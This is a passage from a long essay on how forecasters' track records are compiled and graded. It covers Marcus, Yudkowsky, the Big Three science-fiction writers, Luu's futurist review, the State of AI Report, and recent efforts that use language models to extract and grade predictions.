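Dixon and Kurzweil at least said what they expected. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999's criticism of Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming but adds that nobody can know when. Whenever share prices fall, the pundit reminds everyone of the warning. Because the warning has no date, it can't be counted as a miss, however many years pass without a recession.

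Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability estimates, for slowly revising their views on AI in directions he had "jumped ahead of 6 years earlier". Anyone could check their old estimates, but he had not published comparable ones, so nobody could tell how far ahead he had been or whether he had jumped too far.

One defence was that Yudkowsky might not have time for regular forecasting. Jotto999 answered that Yudkowsky was the one claiming to be more accurate. Others argued that short-term questions can't show how good someone's long-term judgement is. Jotto999 accepted that people who forecast well over three years might still do no better than chance over thirty, but thought they would be more likely to do well than people who had never shown any calibration. Yudkowsky had said he feared that the probabilities he put into words would be "stupider"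 than his intuitions. That may be a good reason not to publish numbers, but it makes it hard to claim to have outperformed people who did.

Jotto999 gave Yudkowsky credit for making bets with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Christiano, since a bet can be lost. A later reviewer agreed that people's confidence in predictions rarely rests on calibration data, but thought the post focused too much on Yudkowsky. The reviewer wrote that few people in Yudkowsky's community had a significant forecasting record, but that the community still did much better than most.

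### Marcus's seven out of seven

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2024 he posted seven short predictions for the year. At the turn of 2025, he wrote in *Review of past predictions* that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

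Marcus later asked Habryka, who had defended Yudkowsky against Garfinkel, to criticise the seven predictions. Habryka used an *inversion test*, writing down the opposite of each prediction and asking which of the two better described what had happened. This helps because a vague statement can seem true until someone compares it with its opposite. A reader of Armstrong's gradings had suggested a similar test for Kurzweil, in which one group would judge his predictions and another would judge their opposites. The reader suspected that the two rates of agreement would add up to more than 100%, as happens with horoscopes.

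Habryka gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1:

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023 | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
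| Very little "moat", or lasting advantage, for anyone | 0.8 | Competition was strong, but the leaders hadn't changed |
| No robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up | 1 | Nobody found one |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Profits across the industry were huge, especially at the chip-maker Nvidia |

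The total was 3.25 out of 7. Marcus called this an "incredibly uncharitable read" and complained most about GPT-5. He said that practically everybody had thought it was imminent, and that he had named it as an explicit yardstick and been right. The record supports him here, because in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving that year at 76%. But his main claim was that there would be no massive advance, and two years later reasoning models look like one. A commenter suggested half credit, which seems about right.

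Marcus also has the stronger argument about profits. His review excludes hardware companies, and "split 7–10 ways" fits the makers of the 7–10 models much better than Nvidia. His case on the number of models is weaker. He said that few existed when he made the prediction and that it surprised people, but he had chosen to give an upper limit, and "at least seven" would have been correct. With full credit for profits and half for GPT-5, Habryka's total would rise to 4.65.

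The prediction about adoption is harder to settle. Marcus said that many companies had tried the technology without really adopting it. Habryka's "opposite" of modest adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest in US history, so widespread adoption at a slower pace fits neither the prediction nor its opposite. The result of the inversion test can therefore depend on which opposite the tester chooses. The word "lasting" also made the prediction almost impossible to judge after one year.

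Another reader rewrote Marcus's predictions for 2025 in the voice of an AI enthusiast, reversing the tone but barely changing the facts. Marcus had written that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. The reader's version was that AI could replace up to 5%, and possibly even up to 10%. Either of them could have claimed a hit from the same figures, so a hit would be little evidence of whose general view of AI was better.

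Marcus's review of his other predictions sometimes counts the popularity of an idea as a success, as when he notes that talk of AI "hitting a wall" had spread to CNN and the Wall Street Journal. But journalists can repeat an idea whether or not it is true. Unlike most success lists, the review also admits mistakes. Marcus writes that he was "flat out wrong about investors", that he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024, and that misinformation made with AI had so far done less harm than he feared.

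### Answering one list with another

The Skeptic's Dictionary answers Dixon's famous hit with a list of her misses, which its author, Robert Carroll, admits he chose selectively. The misses are worth knowing because newspapers had mostly left them out, but neither they nor the hit shows how often she was right.

A single hit can be impressive if it was unlikely enough. If someone who has made 50 predictions gets one right that had a 1 in 1,000 chance, luck is a poor explanation, because 50 predictions that unlikely would produce a hit only about 5% of the time. Dixon's Kennedy prediction falls far short of that standard, because it had a 15% chance of coming true and was one of hundreds she made.

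Suppose a forecaster has made 200 predictions, and admirers have accurately listed 20 hits while critics have accurately listed 20 misses. The true number of hits could be between 20 and 180, a success rate of 10% to 90%. A reader who sees both lists may conclude that the rate is about 50%, but the lists are equally long only because both sides stopped at 20. Grading 40 of the 200 predictions chosen at random would usually give a result within about 14 percentage points of the true rate.

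## Collecting and grading every prediction

Before anyone can grade a random 40 of a forecaster's 200 predictions, somebody has to find all 200. The search and the grading involve a lot of small decisions. An auditor who makes those decisions after learning how the predictions turned out can distort the result without meaning to, so a good procedure settles as many as possible in advance:

1. Choose the people and the texts before reading them. An auditor who collects whatever a web search turns up will mostly find predictions that somebody has already praised or mocked.
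2. Extract every claim about the future from those texts, or a random sample of the claims. People who skim will pick out the bold claims and miss the dull ones. They may also miss forecasters who predicted both a thing and its opposite, as Jeane Dixon did with the 1960 election.
3. Copy the exact words, with the date and the edition. Luu notes that Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* originally predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and that Ehrlich later changed this to "1970s and 1980s". Someone who used a later copy would be grading a different prediction.
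4. Write down what would make each claim true, false or undecidable before looking up the answer. A useful test is whether someone who knew every fact about the year in question could give the verdict without asking what the forecaster meant. Without a rule, it is easy to settle on whichever reading suits the outcome.
5. Record how confident the forecaster sounded. Otherwise "may" counts the same as "will certainly", and overconfidence doesn't show.
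6. Merge repeats. A columnist who makes the same prediction in twelve columns has made one prediction, and counting it twelve times would let a single event decide the score.
7. Have at least two people grade separately, and report how often they disagreed. With only one grader, a reader can't tell a good forecaster from a lenient grader.
8. Compare the score with a baseline, so that nobody gets credit for predicting that things will stay as they are.
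9. Report how many claims nobody could resolve, and why. A forecaster who made 98 vague predictions and two clear ones that came true would otherwise have a perfect record.

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, applied several of these steps to political pundits. The five Hamilton College students chose, according to Poynter, 26 people who wrote columns and appeared on the main American Sunday news shows. They sampled 472 predictions from a fixed 16-month period and used a five-point scale that started at "will not happen". Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* reports that most of the 26 did no better than a coin. The fixed sample is a strength, but a coin is a poor baseline. It is right half the time however easy the questions are, so a pundit can beat it by making only safe predictions.

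How forecasters word their confidence can matter as much as their hit rate. In *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred forecasts and said they would probably "agree with" 90–95% of them. A later assessment judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. If Kahn and Wiener expected at least 90 of the hundred to come true by 2000, they were far too confident. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a review that considers a milder reading, in which they gave 90–95% of the items a chance of perhaps 65–90% each. They would then have expected roughly 60 to 85 hits, which is still too many. The reviewer thought the harsher reading more likely.

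An audit with several graders needs a rule for combining their grades. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they often disagreed. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a post on LessWrong, dropped nine volunteers who had skipped a lot of questions and tried several rules on the remaining grades. It counted 14 predictions as "true" when "true" only had to be the most common grade, six when it had to be the median, and three when the average had to be closer to "true" than to "weakly true". An auditor who picks the rule after seeing the grades can therefore more than quadruple the number of hits.

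### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply, made by the economist Tyler Cowen among others, was to ask how well past thinkers had predicted the future, excluding those who are famous because they were right. Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to find out. It graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, who are famous for their stories rather than their predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) says he chose them by searching online for "Big Three", a phrase he vaguely remembered, and taking the names that came up.

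Arb gathered 475 digital files, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored the fiction. Its staff searched the files for predictions, using pattern-matching software and their own reading, and worked with contractors to grade what they found. Each prediction was unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then used only those that looked at least 30 years ahead:

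| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if that whole group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first of these hit rates. He found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and called the overall record "fine". Arb concluded in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

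Asimov's better predictions explain why Karnofsky was impressed. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. One of Heinlein's hits was that nobody would have invented time travel. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

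The time travel example shows why a hit rate needs a baseline, and Karnofsky admits that he had no clear one. Arb instead rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). On predictions rated 4 or 5, leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov was right on 10 of 21, Clarke on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. This is useful evidence against Heinlein in particular. But the raters were guessing what people had thought decades earlier, and could easily know how things had turned out. Leech, who worked on the study, recalls that he "very often smirked at a claim" before realising that it had come true under a different name. Forecasts that other people published in the same years would have been a better comparison.

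### Readers dispute the grades

Arb published its data and offered $5 for each cell that a reader persuaded it to change. Several of the resulting disputes were about Heinlein's predictions for 2000, which he published in Galaxy magazine in February 1952. Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein's predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)* reproduces the first prediction as "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Heinlein added that it was yours when you paid for it.

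Arb took this to mean that ordinary people would buy tickets, and marked it wrong. One reader thought Heinlein meant that the technology was available to anyone willing to fund it, which looks much better in hindsight. Heinlein's later remark that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high" supports this interpretation, since he was evidently counting government programmes. But the same reader pointed out that nobody has yet travelled to another planet, so the prediction may be wrong on either interpretation.

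The reader had more success disputing the grade for Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and an American airborne command post. After the complaint, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader considered it a clear miss. Another reader wondered why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. Arb checked the book, found nothing more precise than a reference to the year 3000, and moved the prediction to the unresolved group.

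These corrections barely change the totals, but they show how much a prediction's meaning depends on the sentences around it, which a spreadsheet of extracts leaves out. Paying for corrections is a cheap way to find such mistakes. However, readers will mostly check the entries that look odd to them, so the errors they find aren't a representative sample of all errors.

### Luu's futurists

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to learn which methods of prediction had worked. Luu left out six of the 14 people on the list, mostly because they had made few predictions that could be found or graded. Only three of the other eight received a percentage that Luu treated as a proper score: 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, and 10% for Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future of business. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were too vague to score. Jacque Fresco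 and Gerard O'Neill had written mainly about dates still far off, and for Buckminster Fuller Luu had only a single interview. Luu found almost nothing correct among these five futurists' clear predictions, but had very few to grade.

Kaku's 3% is also based on few predictions. To avoid picking and choosing, Luu read Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* from the beginning and stopped somewhere in the middle. Luu says the score would be 6% if one prediction received full credit instead of half, so the 3% must be half a hit in about 16 predictions. Luu had merged many claims that depended on microprocessors becoming as cheap as scrap paper, which was fair to Kaku, since they all failed for the same reason.

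Luu's policy was to grade predictions as written. Kaku expected cheap chips to produce smart homes, cars, televisions, clothes, jewellery *and* money by 2020, and Luu marked this wrong because of the "and". Kaku also wrote, "We will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back". Luu called this "directionally pretty good" but marked it wrong because Kaku had implied that such appliances would be everywhere. Kaku may well have meant that, but he didn't write it, and a strictly literal grader would probably have marked the prediction right, since plenty of people were talking to their speakers and televisions by 2020.

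Luu also left out many predictions that seemed too easy, and those that said only that something "may" happen, because no outcome could refute them. One reader was annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while discarding every prediction in which they had expressed doubt, but later accepted that "may" is useless for building a track record. That seems right, but it would still help to know how many of Kaku's claims were hedged, because someone who hedges nine claims in ten and gets the tenth wrong differs from someone who is confidently wrong ten times.

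For contrast, Luu graded the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions from 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years. Luu chose Yegge because he remembered him as someone who had often been right, and he worries that this biases the comparison. He responds that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. This is a reasonable answer if the later predictions are a fair sample, but Luu sampled some old posts without trying to find them all. His finding that people with deep knowledge of a field do better than professional futurists is therefore plausible, but the two groups were chosen in very different ways.

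### Why the two audits disagree

| Choice | Arb and Karnofsky | Luu |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three writers known for fiction | Eight people known as futurists |
| Texts | About a third of their nonfiction | Usually one or two books each, one of them half read; for Kurzweil, a Wikipedia list |
| Graders | Arb's staff and contractors, with payments for corrections | Luu |
| Near misses | Left out of the hit rate | Wrong |
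| "May" claims | Sometimes counted | Left out |
| Easy claims | Counted, with a difficulty rating | Often left out |
| Hit rates | 32–47% | 3–10% |

Luu accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up", particularly by leaving out near misses. The complaint is fair, since a near miss is not a hit, but the rounding accounts for only a small part of the gap. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong lowers the hit rates by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Luu agrees that the three writers would still score well above the futurists.

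The complaint about what Arb counted as a prediction is more serious. One entry that Arb marked unambiguously right is a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another is that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", and a third is that the consequences of pollution will become more apparent, which was already happening. Luu would have left out all three. Questions can't turn out to be right or wrong, so marking them right only adds a hit.

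Nobody seems to have recounted Arb's data without such entries, but one of Karnofsky's categories, limited to technology predictions with a definite date and a difficulty of 4 or 5, gives a rough idea of the result. The three writers made 25 of these predictions, of which 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. The hit rate is 44% even if the ambiguous ones count as wrong. The group is small, and the same graders chose and marked it, but the result suggests that easy and undated claims were not the main reason for the higher scores.

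The remaining explanations are that the graders may have read the predictions more or less generously, and that the forecasters themselves may have differed. The available results can't separate these, because Arb and Luu had no forecaster in common. Karnofsky discussed Kurzweil, whose record he placed between "mediocre" and "fine", but he relied on volunteers' grades for different lists of predictions. Arb and Luu could settle much of the question fairly easily by each grading fifty of the predictions the other used, without first seeing the other's grades.

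*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* defends giving some credit for near misses. If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, the prediction was technically wrong, but the essay argues that this is very different from predicting the event for 1965 and still waiting for it. Counting both simply as misses loses useful information. Leaving near misses out of the grading also loses that information, and it raises the forecaster's score.

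The data collector at Arb had readily agreed that most of the entries were nothing like the precise questions that forecasters answer today. This matters more to Luu's argument than to Karnofsky's. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and it isn't if writers who put in little effort got around 40% of their non-obvious claims right. Luu wanted to know whose methods deserve imitation, and a 40% hit rate on loosely worded claims is much less useful for deciding that. Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" and Luu's verdict of mostly wrong differ more than the evidence behind them does.

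### How partial credit changes a score

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. This avoids much of the trouble that Arb and Luu had, because the predictions are already in a list and have a deadline. According to the State of AI Report, the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and has since graded include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The score depends on what happens to the 13:

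| Treatment of partial hits | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Count them as half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| Leave them out, as Karnofsky did | 59% | 40% |
| Count them as hits | 67% | 70% |

The *State of AI Report* publishes the first two figures for the full record, which is good practice. The choice of how to count partial hits matters far more for 2025, when they made up half of the predictions. That year was easily the worst so far on the strict count, but better than average if partial hits count as hits.

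A partial hit is supposed to be a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event. Not all 13 fit that description. In 2023 the *State of AI Report* predicted that an investigation would follow the misuse of a company's generative AI in the 2024 US election. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists this as partial, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." The prediction was still unresolved, so the graders should have waited. They also gave a partial grade to a prediction about elections that had not yet taken place.

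Some of the hits were graded generously too. One 2021 prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model that earned the hit reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both conditions. Another prediction, that AI agents would surpass human performance in rich game environments, was counted as a hit on the grounds that two projects made "progress in this direction". A third, that a large AI company would acquire a specialist chip company, passed partly because big companies were building their own chips. A note says that the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the *State of AI Report* says elsewhere that it never edits the original wording.

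If these three became partial hits, the strict score would fall from 48% to 43% and the half-credit score from 57% to 55%. The strict score depends heavily on how easily graders award a full hit, while the half-credit score also rises when they turn misses into partial hits. Readers can check this only because the *State of AI Report* prints each prediction's wording and a reason beside its grade, which is more than most forecasters do.

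The baseline is harder to choose. The *State of AI Report* argues that a coin flip would be an unfair baseline because most of its predictions are about specific, unlikely events. Many are, but its hits also include predictions that Nvidia's challengers would not seriously weaken its position and that global AI governance would make limited progress. On the strict count, someone who bet against all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52%, without showing any insight, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the report's 48% is good. Settling that would require knowing what odds well-informed people gave these events when the predictions appeared.

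### What audits can't recover

An audit can grade only the predictions that survive. Arb used the third of the writers' nonfiction that it could get in digital form, which is unlikely to be a random sample. An essay that readers still share because it aged well is more likely to be online than a forgotten one. Forecasters can also delete posts. If they mostly delete the embarrassing ones, even an honest and complete grading of the rest will overstate their accuracy. Archived copies help only with pages that somebody thought worth saving.

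Other predictions never become public. Google's internal blogs include predictions by Yegge that Luu found interesting, but these are confidential, so outside auditors can't grade them. People also share forecasts with friends or colleagues that they would not put in print. These may be better or worse than their public forecasts, and an auditor can't estimate the difference from the public ones alone.

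An auditor also can't see the predictions a forecaster chose not to make. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of the bets he has settled, with the terms and odds agreed in advance. Luu quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's view that Caplan is good at choosing which bets to accept, and that some luck was involved. In 2008, Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left at the end of that month. Choosing good bets is a valuable skill, but Caplan's record doesn't show how he would do on questions somebody else chose.

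Some forecasters are missing entirely as well. Karnofsky tried to avoid people who were famous for being right, but one reader suspected that being right had still helped the three writers become famous. Critics and fans take decades to settle on the greats of science fiction, and they might have passed over a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous. Luu's list has a similar problem because it contains only people whom Wikipedia's editors considered notable. The editors later deleted one of the entries because they no longer considered its subject notable.

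The amount of work involved makes this worse. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, estimates that the work on the three writers took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Few people will do that much work for a forecaster who isn't already well known. Automated grading may make it practical to include some lesser-known forecasters, and Karpathy, in *Hall of Fame*, has used it on ordinary commenters' posts from ten years earlier. But it can't include people whose predictions from 1964, right or wrong, nobody kept.

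## Records compiled by language models

Grading old predictions used to take weeks, and language models can now do much of it in hours. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025) describes using one to grade the discussions of the 930 articles on the front pages of the forum Hacker News in December 2015. A program sent each discussion to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asked it to work out what had happened since, name the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade the commenters. The run took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a discussion.

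Karpathy doesn't ask the model to list the predictions or specify what would have made each one true, so a commenter could earn an A for a remark that predicted nothing. He also tells the model to use "our benefit of hindsight". Hindsight made Fischhoff's students overrate how foreseeable the outcome had been, and a model that learned from human writing may well do the same.

Models save less time when the texts are hard to get. Spicer estimated that more than half the work in Arb's study of the three science-fiction writers went into collecting the texts, a step that faster grading would not have shortened. Newsletters and forum threads are already online and machine-readable, which may be why several of the largest automated records cover people who post about technology.

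### From a text to a verdict

Anyone compiling a proper record has to find the predictions (*extraction*), put repeated or related ones together (*grouping*), resolve each one, and check how often these steps went wrong.

During extraction, a model can throw out predictions that it should have kept. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of automated fact-checking, the first model wrongly rejected a significant number of checkable claims as unverifiable, and GPT-4 then recovered many of them. Without that second pass, nobody would have noticed the loss, because rejected claims don't appear in the final record. A model can also keep sentences that nobody can grade. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) relied on checkable claims picked out by hand because its news stories were often vague or subjective, a problem that is presumably worse in opinion columns.

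The best evidence for the later stages comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), in which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them some months later. To find duplicates, the system turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups questions with similar numbers, and has a model check whether any in the same group are the same. A record of a columnist's predictions needs this step even more, but it has to keep "by 2025" and "by 2030" separate, since one prediction can fail and the other succeed.

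Bosse and colleagues resolved 1,499 questions using three copies of an agent (a model that can search the web by itself) based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, so they also ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on those. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The system had resolved two questions as yes instead of no, or the reverse, and had answered two others that it should have annulled.

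That is a good result, but the questions were unusually easy to resolve. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine, after other agents rejected any that might be ambiguous. Commentators' sentences are not filtered for ambiguity in this way before publication.

Even a grader with a low error rate can badly distort some forecasters' records. Suppose someone calls 100 things 99% certain and is right about 99 of them. If the grader gets 2% of its verdicts wrong, the record will show about three misses instead of one, and a well-calibrated forecaster will look overconfident.

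Graders also need evidence of what happened. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) tested how well models could label claims true, false or unverifiable, with and without related fact-checks from an existing collection. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Mistral Large scored 27 without the fact-checks and 63 with them. Newer models contain more information, but not about events after their training ends, and people often want to grade predictions whose deadlines have just passed, most of which have no fact-check.

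A model may not use the right evidence even when it has it. In *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025), a model marked a true news item about "Prime Minister Keir Starmer" as false because it had learned that Rishi Sunak held the job, even though its search results named Starmer. Other models make the opposite mistake and accept false evidence. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), adding an invented news article to the material that models used to forecast flipped their decision about half the time. When asked directly, the models labeled at least 92% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. A model grading a recent prediction has the same difficulty weighing evidence, because the outcome is newer than its training data.

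Using several models to check each other helps less than one might hope, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the system that Bosse and colleagues built, two copies of Gemini with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while a third copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on about 100. None of the three would have annulled any question, because they tended to take search snippets at face value. All five annulments came from Claude. Even so, the system caught only one of the three questions in the human sample that deserved annulment. This is worrying for records of commentators, who make many claims that nobody can resolve.

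People therefore still have to check a sample. The expert took about 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that rate, one person would need about 22 hours to check 100 questions and about eight working weeks to check all 1,499.

### The Gary Marcus dataset

When Gary Marcus graded his own predictions for 2024, he chose seven and passed them all. A much larger record appeared in March 2026. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt says it covers "every testable claim" in the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, a total of 2,218 claims. Goldblatt ran the posts through two pipelines (programs that process text in several steps). One used Claude to score each claim on the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The other used ChatGPT and worked with 164 broader themes.

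Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the checkable claims, and at his best when he was specific and technical. Some figures come from a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the site frontpage, in which Goldblatt answered critics:

| Subject | Claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 120 | Evidence supports 57% |
| An AI bubble | 63 | Evidence contradicts 41% |

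The two percentages measure different things, since a claim without support may be undecided rather than wrong. Goldblatt added that the evidence contradicted Marcus most on his claims that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was "hitting a wall", and that he made more of these claims as the contrary evidence accumulated.

The dataset has a big advantage over lists of hits and misses, because Goldblatt didn't choose the claims by their outcomes. But no human had verified the verdicts, and several commenters thought this made them close to worthless. When Goldblatt invited readers to report wrong scores, one replied that this amounted to asking strangers to do work Goldblatt should have done already. Arb had also asked readers for corrections, but it paid for them, and its staff and contractors had graded the predictions first.

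Readers have little evidence with which to check a score. One commenter asked why the dataset marked as "supported" a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that there was real evidence for this, including investigations by the US road safety agency, but that the dataset showed none of it. "Right now it's just 'Claude said so,'" Goldblatt wrote, and described the record as closer to a first draft than a final verdict. The figures in Goldblatt's essay came from the Claude pipeline. The ChatGPT pipeline did use sources, but they were AI companies' own documents, which seldom confirm criticism of the companies.

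Another objection was that language models were judging claims about language models. Goldblatt admitted to having no clean answer. The direction of any bias is unclear, because a model might have learned to describe AI favorably, or it might repeat the criticisms in its training data, some of which Marcus wrote. The two pipelines agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, but that is only mildly reassuring if Claude and ChatGPT learned from the same articles. If Marcus is right that models are unreliable, readers also have a reason to doubt the models' findings in his favor.

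Many of the 2,218 claims aren't predictions. The dataset labels some of them "descriptive", including the claim that driver-assistance systems are nowhere close to handling real-world complexity. A commenter who had read the final data found "supported" entries that were banal or just opinions, among them "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Marcus needed no foresight to write a true statement like this, and enough such entries would inflate his average.

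The dataset also scores each claim separately, although Marcus often uses some claims to support others. Suppose a columnist writes that chatbots make things up, that they are expensive to run and that companies are struggling to use them, and concludes that the industry will collapse within a year. If the first three claims are true but the industry doesn't collapse, the columnist scores 75%, even though the conclusion misled anyone who acted on it. One commenter suggested linking claims like these and giving less credit for true claims that support a false one. That would be a little unfair, since chatbots do make things up whatever happens to the industry. It would be better to record which claims are conclusions and report their score separately.

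The date of grading also matters, particularly for the crash. On 5 November 2026, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the AI bubble "may finally have popped", and a day later that markets had dropped $2.5 trillion. If he had predicted a crash without giving a date, the claim was still undecided in March, and a grader who marked it as contradicted was too hasty, though one bad day for shares doesn't prove him right about the industry.

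### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu used a language model to find Zitron's predictions but graded them himself. Zitron is the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu has come across. A Reddit post mocking Zitron's failed predictions prompted the review. The post came from a forum for enthusiasts of fast AI progress, and Luu couldn't tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly.

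For his earlier review of futurists, Luu read each author until they became repetitive. He thought Zitron repeats himself so much that this method would have had him stop after a few predictions, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without favouring right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He sometimes decided that ChatGPT had misread a post, and most of those misreadings would have given Zitron another miss, making the record unfairly harsh if no human had checked it. The list may still favour predictions that other people have already quoted, which Luu couldn't correct by reading the linked posts.

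Luu concluded that Zitron is "wrong on the predictions and also wrong on the reasoning". Zitron had written that Google's target of 500 million users for its chatbot Gemini was so unrealistic that the chief executive should have been fired. Gemini reached 750 million users by the deadline. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

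The Meta example is useful because Luu also judged Zitron's claim on the evidence available when Zitron made it. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimates that Facebook's monthly users had fallen, when most other estimates and Meta's own reports pointed to growth. That was a weak basis for the claim before anyone saw the 2025 revenue. Luu is less convincing when he puts Zitron's confidence in some predictions at 99.9999% or more. Zitron never gave that number, though he was obviously sure of himself when he called for a chief executive to be fired.

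The Reddit list contained a mistake that was unfair to Zitron. According to the list, he had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction hadn't failed. Luu didn't count it as a hit either. OpenAI expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and a company in that position has to find money or go under, so the prediction was nearly a tautology.

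Luu left out such obvious claims, along with those that no outcome could refute. This is sensible, but it gives the grader a lot of power, because a prediction can look much more obvious once it has come true. A grader could deal with this by deciding which claims are too obvious before looking up the outcomes, and by publishing the ones left out. The number of claims that can't be refuted is also informative. Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu noticed that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards. A score based only on gradable claims wouldn't show this change.

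In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron calls his work thorough and writes that he takes "great pains to know subjects well". His defenders often respond that criticism refutes some points but ignores others. Luu finds this frustrating because he needed more than a thousand words to answer one small part of one talk. Cheap automated checking could help by letting a critic cover every claim in the talk, so the defenders could see that nothing was missing.

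Luu acknowledged that he found it hard to stay careful while reading so much that he considered wrong, and thought that a team of independent raters would do better. After publication, a reader pointed out that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, and he corrected it. He had also asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the facts. ChatGPT found everything that Claude found and more, but it also flagged jokes. At least one error remains. The review states that Kurzweil scored 7% on the same predictions he had graded at 86%, but the two figures come from different lists.

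### The Hacker News ledger

HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* covers many more forecasters. The site archived 670 discussions, extracted 14,035 forecasts and sorted recurring ideas into 681 groups. By 29 November 2026 it had graded 5,807 forecasts, and 41% had come true "cleanly". Grading that many by hand, at 13 minutes each, would take one person more than seven months of full-time work, so models presumably did most of the grading.

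The 41% leaves out about 130 forecasts that the site called unresolvable, and treats partly true ones as failures. Counting those as hits would raise it to 53%. A different problem shows up when one looks at the years the forecasts were about:

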